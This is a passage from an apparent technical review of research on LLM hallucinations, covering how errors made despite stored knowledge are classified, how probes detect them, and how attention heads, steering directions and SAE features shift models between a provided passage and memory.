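They sorted the answers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to trivia and web questions, as follows:

1. Ask each question six times without a passage. If all six answers are right, the model has the knowledge. If none is right, it lacks the knowledge. Drop the 3–5% of questions in between.
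2. Ask the known questions again with a different preamble, and keep those that the model now gets wrong.
3. Measure how certain the model was of each of these wrong answers, for example by the probability of the first token. Certainty is high if it exceeds the cut-off that best separates wrong answers from right ones.

The preambles included requests for accuracy, a hesitant speaker, ordinary assistant instructions, and a story with typos about a student who only needs to pass a test. With these preambles, the models got 3–14% of the questions they had answered correctly in the first test wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the preamble told it to be truthful and accurate. The first test included three worked examples and the later prompts only one, so the preamble may not be the only cause of the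 change.

They tested the division by steering the models. For each group of errors, they took the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers in 48 attention heads, and added it while the model answered. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already contains the right answer. It corrected 13–21% of the trivia errors that models made despite having the knowledge and 5–7% of those they made without it. The gap supports the division, though most errors in both groups remained. Errors that a new preamble can cause may also be unusually easy to reverse, which could explain some of the gap.

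In a given model, only 29–47% of the errors caused by either of two preambles were caused by both. Yet when Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate errors from correct answers under one preamble, it lost less than 5% in performance under the others. They infer that errors made despite knowledge share an underlying mechanism. The safer conclusion is that these errors share a signal, because the probe read the last token of the answer and may have detected a mismatch between the finished answer and what the model has stored, however the mismatch arose.

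### How many right answers count as knowledge?

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, set a much lower bar for knowledge. When a model gets a question wrong, they ask it again with paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different amounts of randomness. They then sort the original error:

- It is a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer at least once. The name comes from a trick question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say two, though they know it was Noah's ark.
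- It is expressed uncertainty if the model is never right but says at least once that it is unsure. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.
- It is a confabulation if the model is confidently wrong every time.

The table shows the shares for closed-book questions, with ten paraphrases per question.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
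| All ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One also invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Inviting the model to abstain therefore affected almost only the questions it never got right. If there is a shared step at which models answer or abstain, better abstention might prevent many confabulations but few semantic illusions. However, the shift probably overstates the effect, because a single expression of doubt under any tested condition moves a question out of the confabulation group.

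The two groups of errors also respond differently to correction. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. As in the steering study, errors were easier to correct without new information when the model could already give the right answer.

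The two tests of knowledge would still classify many questions differently. For the median question in the semantic illusion group, Gemma 3 12B answered only 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B only 13%. Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six. They repeated the same prompt instead of rewording it, which may be why so few of their questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. With enough paraphrases, many of the errors they attribute to missing knowledge might turn out to be semantic illusions.

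Some semantic illusions may also be lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right each time, it has a 79% chance of at least one right answer in 30 independent tries (1 − 0.95³⁰). The labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases, which limits how much luck can explain, but there is no clear point where knowledge begins. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024), an earlier attempt at this kind of division, describes knowledge as a spectrum and studies only its two ends.

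### Confident errors

Having a model abstain when it is uncertain would not catch every error. Simhi and colleagues induced errors on questions whose answers the models knew, and the models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of those errors, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

These confident errors recurred across preambles more often than expected by chance. On web questions, Llama's high-certainty errors under different preambles overlapped by about 26%, compared with 5% for random samples of its errors of the same size. Detectors based on certainty did well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones, while probes of the model's activations were more consistent. Training a probe on extra examples of confident errors improved its performance on them by 1–5%.

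Chat training may increase the share of errors made with high certainty. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the pretrained version of Mistral, and of at least 0.9 in the chat version.

### Wrong answers that follow the path of correct recall

Another way to divide errors is by how the model arrived at them. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama lived and worked there, so the two names often appear together in training data, and the model has relied on that association to give a false answer. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably has no such association to rely on.

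Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call these associated and unassociated hallucinations. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, and separated the errors in three steps:

1. Block attention to the person's name, so that later tokens cannot draw on it.
2. Measure how far this shifts the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
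3. Compare the shift with the average for correct answers. An error with a larger shift is associated, and the rest are unassociated.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about 16% of its errors were associated. Associated errors were more common for famous people, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. Unassociated errors made up 34% of answers about the most popular subjects and 94% about the least popular.

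Associated errors looked much like correct recall at each of the three steps that Geva and colleagues described. In the early and middle layers, the vectors for the person's name were about as long in associated errors as in correct answers, but up to about 5% shorter in unassociated errors. Attention then carried a similar amount of information about the person to the last token in associated errors and correct answers. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token vectors in the same group was about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but 0.5 for unassociated errors. When the model has little information about the person, the vectors for prompts with the same wording remain similar.

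This makes sense if a model uses the same process to retrieve what it associates with a name, whether or not the result is true. It also makes associated errors hard to detect. The table gives the AUROC that Cheang and colleagues measured for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
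| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Training a model to refuse had similar limits. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new unassociated cases but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new associated cases.

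Some of the resemblance to correct recall comes from the labels. An error is labelled associated according to the effect of blocking attention to the name, so attention to the name will matter for these errors by definition. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the other measurements for independent support, but those may not be fully independent either. When a model strongly favours one answer, that answer's probability can fall further once attention to the name is blocked, so the rule may select confident errors. That alone could explain why the probability of the answer is useless for detecting them.

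These results seem to conflict with the success of Simhi and colleagues' probes, which detected errors that models made despite being able to give the right answer. But Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the model had that ability. Some of their associated errors may be falsehoods that the model learned and would repeat however the question was worded. Such an answer may not conflict with anything else in the model, so a probe would have little to detect.

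### Evidence in the question and evidence in the answer

Even a successful probe may rely on different evidence in different cases. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then blocked attention from the rest of the text to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" If this flipped the probe's prediction, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. They used 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

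Signs of two groups appeared even before this sorting. The distribution of a measure of how much the question's key words influenced the probe had two peaks, one near zero. After the sorting, blocking the key words shifted the probe's estimates greatly in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the others. Blocking random words from the question had much less effect.

Two further experiments supported the distinction. When Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with one from another question, verdicts flipped far more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones. When they ran the model on its answer alone, without the question, the verdicts in answer-anchored cases barely changed, which suggests that the evidence in those cases lies in the answer itself.

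Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known subjects, and the models answered them more accurately than answer-anchored cases, which more often involved rare subjects. A natural interpretation is that when a model has stored facts about the subject, the probe can detect whether the answer fits them. When the model has no such facts, the probe can use only the answer itself.

The distinction is useful in practice. On web questions with Llama 3 8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70. Using separate probes for the two kinds of case, weighted by another classifier, raised this to 0.75. Adjusting the attention between question and answer to suit each case raised it to 0.79.

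However, the labels describe how a probe classifies an answer as right or wrong, which may not match how the model made the error. The link with accuracy could also be partly an artefact. If blocking the question mostly pushes the probe's output towards "wrong", answers already classified as wrong can't flip. They will all count as answer-anchored, which alone will make that group look less accurate.

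The answer-anchored signal can't show whether an answer is faithful to a passage, because the same answer, such as "Brazil", can be faithful to one passage and unfaithful to another. A detector of unfaithful answers needs something like the question-anchored signal, but with information from the passage.

### Sorting the Belarus and Romania answers again

Applied to the question about Belarus and Romania, these divisions put some errors made with a passage beside errors made without one:

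| What the model has learned | Error without a passage | Error with a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Little about either country's borders | "Moldova", as a guess | "Moldova", when the passage is about the Ramayana |
| The right answer, but also a strong link between Romania and Moldova | "Moldova", but "Ukraine" after rewording | "Moldova", though both the passage and its memory support "Ukraine" |
| A falsehood | "Moldova", however the question is worded | "Moldova", against the true passage about Ukraine |
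| The right answer, firmly | none | "Ukraine", against the altered passage or when the passage is about the Ramayana |

The case for grouping the two failures together is strongest when a model has little relevant knowledge and guesses. It lacks the answer with or without the Ramayana passage, and should abstain either way. Both answers would count as confabulations if the model never expressed doubt and never got the question right. They would count as unassociated hallucinations if they hardly depended on the names of the countries.

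When a model has learned the right answer but a strong association leads it to a wrong one, abstaining would leave that knowledge unused. An association can override information in the prompt in the same way. Hu and colleagues give an example in which many models recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

A learned falsehood falls into different categories under these divisions. If the model always says "Moldova", it lacks the knowledge by Simhi and colleagues' test, and if the model is always confident, the error is a confabulation. But the error may also be an associated hallucination, because the answer can depend heavily on the names in the question. A single label such as "doesn't know" would therefore cover both missing and false memories, though only a missing memory is likely to leave the model uncertain.

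"Ukraine" fits the new division least well. It is the standard example of an unfaithful answer when the model is given the altered passage about Brazil, but the most similar answer given without a passage is correct. If Cheang and colleagues are right that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling what it has learned, a detector trained on closed-book errors should tend to classify "Ukraine" as correct. So even if this way of dividing errors is right, it groups only some unfaithful answers with false recall.

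The division also leads to a testable prediction. A probe trained on closed-book guesses should detect "Moldova" with the Ramayana passage better than it detects closed-book errors that the model made despite knowing the answer. If the probe detects those closed-book errors better, the presence of a passage matters more than the division implies.

### Most of the evidence comes from closed-book questions

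The main objection to the grouping in the table is that it is largely an inference. Simhi and colleagues studied only closed-book questions and leave questions with passages to future work. Cheang and colleagues used short factual completions, and Luo and colleagues used questions and answers alone. Kim and colleagues chose closed-book questions so that the answer could come only from the model's memory. A passage gives the model a second source, so whether it "has the knowledge" depends on which source counts.

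Tong and colleagues applied the same categories to trivia and a reading test. Their detector blanks out the keyword that most affects the model's choice between two answers, then measures how the model responds to the remaining words. They expect it to work best when a misleading association has overridden knowledge the model has. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.949 on trivia and 0.919 on the reading test.

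The detector's similar scores on the two tests do not show that errors with and without a passage share a mechanism. Such distractions made up a majority of the errors on the reading test but a small minority of those on trivia, so the detector's high score on trivia must come mostly from other kinds of error.

An earlier study by an overlapping team comes closer to a direct comparison than HACK does. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected errors made despite knowledge, both with and without passages. For the passages, they used altered texts from *DisentQA*, the source of the Brazil example, and kept questions that the model could answer from memory in at least four of five tries. In one example, the model's memorized answer for the number of chromosomes in human cells is 46, but the text gives 2.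 They counted an error when the model clearly preferred its memorized answer to the one in the text.

The closed-book errors were collected by putting three wrong worked examples before a question the model could answer, then looking for cases where the right answer fell in the model's ranking. The examples and the space for the model's reply were all labeled "wrong answer". A model that then gave a wrong answer was arguably following the pattern correctly, so these cases may be weak evidence about ordinary false recall.

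Another, deeper difference between the two sets is that the model's knowledge should have prevented the closed-book errors but supplied the wrong answers in the passage cases, where "46" is wrong only according to the text. Both count as errors made despite knowledge, but making the model rely more on its memory should reduce the closed-book errors and worsen the passage errors.

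## Is there one switch between the passage and memory?

In a knowledge conflict, recall and copying compete. The model can answer "Ukraine" from memory or "Brazil" from the altered passage. If a single component or direction always settled this choice, developers could stop a model from overriding the passage by adjusting that component or direction.

Researchers can now push several models towards answering from the passage or from memory, in one case by setting a single number in one layer. They have not shown that models normally use that number to choose between the two when they conflict, and steering directions found on one topic sometimes fail on another. Even a perfect switch would only choose between the passage and memory, and either can be wrong.

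### Heads that favour one answer

Researchers first looked for a switch in individual attention heads. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used 62,992 prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they measured how much each of the 384 heads added to the logit of the memorized city compared with the city in the prompt. They then rescaled the heads that most consistently favoured the memorized city (memory heads) or the city in the prompt (in-context heads).

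Multiplying one attention head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share of memorized answers from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head had a much smaller effect, raising memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. The negative multiplier also reverses the head's normal effect, making it suppress the memorized city instead of promoting it. So changing the head's output can change the answer, but the head need not be the reason the model sometimes follows the prompt without intervention.

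This head looks more like part of the model's knowledge of geography than a general switch. Its weights mainly promoted geographical words. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, rescaling the head made the model give both the memorized answer and the prompt's answer less often, and invalid answers more often.

*Competition of Mechanisms* extended the question from single heads to the whole network, and found positions where changing the attention controls the relative strength of the two answers. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced its main results in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, including the finding that different heads specialize in the two answers. But heads were much less specialized in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

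*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to groups of heads. It again separated memory heads, which recall an attribute from the weights, from context heads, which retrieve it from the provided text. The paper tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on questions they could answer correctly without a text. As in ordinary recall, information about the question reached the last token first, and the two kinds of head then added their competing answers in the later layers. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer from memory, blocking the last token's attention to the false city in the text made the memorized answer more likely, and blocking its attention to the country's name made that answer less likely.

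They then removed one group of heads at a time, a method they call PH3. Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing context heads raised the average share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. This controls the source of the answer in both directions much better than a single head does. But on this account, each group adds to the logits of its own answer and the model gives the answer with the larger total, so no component selects the source. ReDeEP describes a similar imbalance between copying heads and late MLP sublayers.

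A model's answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the passage or from memory. In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements about a country's capital, one true and one false. The model chose the city that matched its memory 97.6% of the time, but it copied that city from the true statement and no longer extracted it from the country's name.

### The same head can change sides

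All of these experiments used short, direct conflicts. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when a fluent paragraph supports the same false answer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the text's answer in one-sentence conflicts. For two of them, removal made that answer less likely when the text was a paragraph. The effect of removing one of these heads changed from +0.13 with the sentence to −0.17 with the paragraph.

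The same head can contribute to both the answer from the passage and the answer from memory, which they call a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. The balance depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. "Memory head" therefore describes what a head does on certain inputs, and the description may not hold for others.

The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. With the misleading paragraph, the memorized answer had a probability of only 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to just 0.14, even though removing each of the ten alone had raised it. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

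Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid this:

1. Using four examples, find heads whose rescaling helps the desired answer in every type of conflict, and keep about five.
2. Run the model normally and record the output of those heads.
3. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the recorded outputs.

Because the recordings come from a run without interventions, one intervention cannot distort what another adds. JuICE worked on six models and almost completely reversed their preference for the passage, even when the false answer came in a persuasive paragraph. It works by selecting the few heads that behave consistently, so its success does not support the idea that most heads always favor either the passage or memory.

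### What tips the balance

Models have no stable preference for the passage or for memory, since small changes to the prompt can change which one they use. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment with false capitals on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families, and added five other kinds of fact. The table lists the main factors they found that affect which source a model uses.

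| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | more answers from memory (rank correlation 0.53), but the strength varies by family |
| More frequently mentioned country | more answers from memory in 17 of 31 models, no effect in the two largest Qwen3 models |
| Training after pretraining | answers from memory fall by 13 points in Qwen3 and 5 in Ministral 3 Reasoning, but rise by 21 in Ministral 3 Instruct |
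| Fluent paragraph instead of one false sentence | more answers from the text in all 31 models (median 19 points, range 1 to 57) |
| Unrelated prose between the false sentence and the question | answers from the text rise by up to 64 points or fall by up to 39, depending on the model |
| False sentence stated twice | 85–97% of answers from the text in every Pythia model |
| False sentence negated ("is not London") | up to 42 points fewer answers from the text in Pythia |
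| Different wording of the question | answers from memory change by up to 95 points |

The last result is the strongest evidence against a fixed preference. Qwen3 14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. The model's memory and the false statement were the same in both cases. There could still be a switch that the prompt's wording sets, but results from a single template could not establish its normal position. The numbers may differ in ordinary chat use, because Fouilhé and colleagues gave all models raw text without chat formatting and let them write only ten tokens.

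Some models appear to favor the text over memory only because they have no memory that conflicts with it. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, named none of the book authors correctly even when the prompt contained no false statement.

According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a model's certainty about a memorized answer made little difference to whether it followed a single conflicting text in four of five models. These four followed the text 97–100% of the time when their certainty was low and 94–99% when it was high. So certainty, which is useful for sorting closed-book errors, may not help much in predicting whether a model will follow a provided text or its memory.

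A text can suppress recall even when it doesn't offer a competing answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which an unrelated passage led six models to disregard what they had learned in over 60% of cases. Competition between two answers can't explain this result, because an unrelated passage doesn't supply one. The model may also respond to the mere presence of a text.

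### A single number that controls the choice

The work on heads looked for components that promote each answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked instead for the decision itself. They gave models a false statement and a question, along with an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct until it followed both instructions well, so that they could compare two runs that differed in nothing but the instruction:

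1. Swap the output of attention sublayers at the last token between the two runs, and find the layers where this flips the answer. Layers 12 to 16 were enough.
2. At layer 16, train a direction u so that swapping only the activation's component along u flips the answer.
3. Delete the instruction from the prompt and set that component to a fixed value c.

The last step replaces the activation h with

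h′ = h − (u · h)u + c u

Here u has length 1, and u · h is the component of h along it. The formula replaces that component with c and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. If the prompt says the capital of France is London, setting c to 6 should make the model answer "London", and setting it to −6 should make it answer "Paris".

The timing supports the idea of a switch. The choice of source was mostly settled by layer 16, but the text's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. The memorized answer and the text's answer also entered the residual stream at different layers. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model first encodes which source to use, and later layers use this signal to load the matching answer. In the account based on memory and context heads, both answers are instead present and the model outputs the stronger one.

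They scored the control by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer for both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with the control, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked in the original Instruct model, which had no training on the task. That model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The direction also worked in the pretrained base model when the prompt included ten examples, but the model scored zero without them.

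The researchers learned the direction from statements about facts such as capitals and manufacturers, but it could also steer answers to questions that needed an extra step of reasoning and to sums in which the prompt redefined a number. It steered answers better when the model could copy them directly from the text. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, although each model family needed its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, later found similar directions in six models that take images as input, where the conflict is between a picture (say, of a horse with the wrong number of legs) and the model's stored knowledge of horses.

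### Steering with SAE features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used many SAE features instead of one direction. Their method, SpARE, sorts conflicts that a model has already answered by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. It then keeps the features whose activity is most informative about which source the model used, and assigns each feature to the source for which it is more active.

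SpARE steers a model towards memory by subtracting the passage features, removing no more of each than is present, and raising the memory features to their typical level. It does the reverse to steer towards the passage. Steering worked best in the middle layers, where probes also best detected whether a passage contradicted the model's memory.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the desired source. NQSwap and Macnoise are question sets whose passages contradict the original answers.

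| Model and questions | Memory: before → after | Passage: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQSwap | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQSwap | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

Steering towards memory was less successful than steering towards the passage in every case. Zhao and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to follow the passage. Another, simpler reason may be that the passage states its answer outright, while a memorized answer can be too weak for the model to give it even after steering reduces support for the passage's answer.

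The edit had to both remove the features of the unwanted source and add the features of the desired one. With only the removal, the model gave neither answer, and with only the addition, it did worse than with no steering. The features therefore seem to carry something the model needs to answer at all, as well as a choice between the two sources. Steering towards memory also made the activations look more like those from a passage that agrees with memory. This might be a drawback in practice, since the model could lose the information that its sources disagree.

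### How close do these controls come to a switch?

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used a simpler method to obtain a direction. They took the average activation for questions asked alone, subtracted the average for the same questions with a false passage, and added a multiple of the difference at a single layer. A positive multiple favours memory, and a negative one favours the passage. They compared this method with the earlier ones on the same NQSwap questions and found these percentages of answers from the desired source:

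| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, memory | Llama 3.1 8B, passage | Gemma 2 9B, memory | Gemma 2 9B, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7 | 49.4 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| Removing heads (PH3) | 48.3 | 52.4 | 61.5 | 54.3 |
| Running twice (JuICE) | 53.4 | 54.5 | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Learned direction | 53.5 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| SAE features (SpARE) | 58.7 | 52.7 | 77.3 | 68.3 |
| Difference of averages | 56.8 | 55.5 | 80.9 | 65.4 |

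A true switch should score close to 100% in both directions, and none of these methods does. In Llama, the best method produced the passage's answer only 6 percentage points more often than no steering did. Steering towards the passage was also harder here than steering towards memory, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues found. Which direction is harder seems to depend on the prompts and scoring as well as the model.

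Transfer between datasets was also uneven. In Llama, a direction derived from NQSwap raised the share of memorized answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on a dataset of short, fluent conflicts, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering towards the passage also helped with tasks that don't necessarily involve a conflict, such as finding facts in long conversation histories. Lou and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects a general preference for information in the prompt.

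One of their controls suggests the direction may be even less specific. They made another direction using irrelevant passages instead of false ones. On the dataset of short and fluent conflicts, it raised the share of memorized answers to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for a direction based on false passages. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the passage giving a rival answer. The direction may largely track whether there is a text to consult, which would fit the finding that unrelated passages suppress recall.

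### Do models use such a direction without intervention?

Steering can push activations far beyond their usual values, so it may work through a mechanism that the model rarely uses without steering. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) avoids this by changing activations only by amounts that occur naturally. Its prompts keep a false claim the same but vary how authoritative it sounds. For example, one says that the grass is "definitely purple", and another calls this an "unverified rumor". Qwen2.5 7B followed the false claims 90% of the time with the authoritative wording and 14% with the doubtful wording.

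They found a direction for authority from true claims, so that it could not simply represent a conflict. Then they swapped the components along this direction between paired prompts with false claims, at eight layers. This shrank the gap between authoritative and doubtful wording by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. Random directions had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but the percentages overstate its role. If the exchange had transferred the whole effect of authority, the doubtful prompts would have behaved like the authoritative ones and vice versa, reversing the gap, which counts as 200% on this scale. Each exchange moved the choice only about a third of the way in Qwen and about 15% of the way in OLMo, so most of authority's influence must have come from something else in the activations.

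The direction also transferred poorly. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57%. On colour questions, the direction learned from materials closed 21% and the one learned from colours closed 74%. Between facts about states and facts about countries, a transferred direction still separated authoritative from doubtful prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but changing it at any single layer moved the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points. Single-layer exchanges also had smaller effects on the colour questions, so this is a weak test of causation.

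The two groups of results are compatible. Authority is one of many things that affect the choice between passage and memory, and the direction that Minder and colleagues found may lie later in the process, where several influences combine. In their experiments, the values along this direction differed more between the two instructions in models that followed the written instructions better, with a correlation of 0.908. That suggests models use the direction when they are told which source to follow. An ordinary conflict contains no such instruction, and nobody has yet shown that the same direction determines the choice in those cases.

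### Choosing a source does not make the answer true

A hypothetical model has wrongly memorized Moldova as the country bordering Belarus and Romania, and the altered passage it receives says Brazil. An ideal switch adds 2 to the logit of the favoured source's answer and subtracts 2 from the logit of the other answer. The numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | No steering | Towards the passage | Towards memory |
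|---|---|---|---|
| "Brazil" (passage) | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| "Moldova" (memory) | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| "Ukraine" (true) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Answer given | "Moldova" | "Brazil" | "Moldova" |

Steering towards the passage makes the answer faithful to the text. But no position of the switch produces the true answer, "Ukraine", because neither the passage nor the model's memory supports it. If these were the only candidate answers, "Ukraine" would have a probability of 3.5% before steering, 1.7% with the switch set to the passage and 0.7% with it set to memory, so either setting makes the model more confident in something false.

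Steering towards the passage corrects the answer "Moldova" when the passage rightly says "Ukraine", but it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one when memory is right and the passage is wrong. Without a passage, "Moldova" scores 12 and "Ukraine" 9. Setting the switch to memory widens this gap, and setting it to the passage narrows it to 10 against 9, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

Experiments on conflicts tend to hide this problem because they choose facts that the model knows. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the false text, and Lou and colleagues required correct answers to five wordings of each question. On such questions, an answer from memory is also a true answer. Memory is much less dependable on other questions. Even without any false statement, Pythia 12B correctly recalled only 53% of the facts that Fouilhé and colleagues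 tested.

Steering towards memory can damage correct recall. Lou and colleagues applied it to questions that had no conflicting passage and that the model had already answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Since they included only correct answers, the test couldn't show whether steering would have fixed some wrong ones. JuICE did improve factual answers when there was no conflict. Strengthening recall could plausibly put the right answer ahead when the model has retrieved it but not selected it. It cannot help when the model never learned the fact or learned a false one.

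A model's memory may also contain more than one answer. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on invented biographies that gave some people two different universities or employers. The models became more confident through the middle layers, then less confident in the last few, where the stored answers competed. Pham and colleagues found no attention heads that resolve such conflicts in general. Even if a switch made a model use memory instead of the passage, it would not determine which stored answer the model gives.

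To set the switch correctly, a system would need to identify which source is right for each question, and the cues that influence models in these experiments are poor evidence of that. For example, models are more likely to follow a false statement when it is repeated or described as definite. A closed-book question comes with no passage to switch to, so the system would have to detect from the model's own activations that its memory is wrong.

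## Does a detector trained on one failure catch the other?

Suppose a developer has labelled thousands of trivia answers as right or wrong and trained a probe to flag the wrong ones. If the probe also flagged answers that misreport a provided contract, the developer could skip a second round of labelling. That result would also be evidence that false recall and unfaithfulness share a signal inside the model, even if different components produce the two errors.

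The evidence so far suggests that detectors transfer weakly at best between the two failures. In the closest thing to a direct test, probes trained on closed-book questions detected unfaithful answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on unfaithful answers. But detectors trained on one set of passages also fail on another, so poor transfer between the two failures doesn't show that the model represents them differently.

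### What a transfer test can show

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one failure and apply it to the other without retraining. The resulting score means little without two equally important comparisons. The first is with a probe trained on the target failure, which shows how much signal there was to find. A transferred probe that scores 0.70 has done well if the specialised probe scores 0.72, and badly if the specialised probe scores 0.95. The second is with the transferred probe's score on a new dataset of the failure it was trained on. If a probe trained on trivia scores poorly on a second set of trivia questions, its poor score on questions about a supplied contract may have nothing to do with the presence of a text.

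If a detector trained on one failure also catches the other well, that is evidence of a shared signal, but the signal may be incidental, such as unusually long wrong answers in both datasets.

Poor transfer is harder to interpret, because a probe may have learned a cue specific to its dataset. In an invented example, only two numbers in the activations matter. The first, g, reflects whether the answer is right. The second, c, reflects the answer's length, which happens to correlate with right answers in one dataset and with wrong answers in the other.

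| Dataset | Right answers (g, c) | Wrong answers (g, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| With passages | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A probe that subtracts the average wrong answer from the average right one learns the direction (2, 4) on the closed-book set. On the set with passages, it scores right answers 2×1 + 4×(−2) = −6 and wrong answers +6, so it ranks the wrong answer above the right one in every pair. But g separates right from wrong perfectly in both sets. A probe trained on the two sets together learns the direction (2, 0), which uses only g and so works on both.

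If a jointly trained probe detects both failures, that doesn't prove they share a signal either. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and the probe can add one direction that works on closed-book errors to another that works on unfaithful answers, provided the two don't interfere.

The choice of passages matters too. The table shows how two ideal probes would treat answers to the question about Belarus and Romania.

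| Setting and answer | Probe for truth about the world | Probe for support in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| No passage, "Moldova" | flags it | has no passage to check against |
| Passage agrees, "Moldova" | flags it | flags it |
| Passage conflicts, "Brazil" | flags it | accepts it |
| Passage conflicts, "Ukraine" | accepts it | flags it |

If every passage in a test agrees with the facts, a probe for truth can detect unfaithful answers perfectly without using the passages. When a passage contradicts the facts, the same probe would mark the passage's answer as unfaithful and the true answer as faithful, so its AUROC for unfaithfulness on these conflicts would be 0. A test without such passages therefore can't distinguish a truth probe from a faithfulness probe.

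### Probes trained on plain facts

When the direction that a linear probe learns separates true statements from false ones, researchers call it a truth direction.

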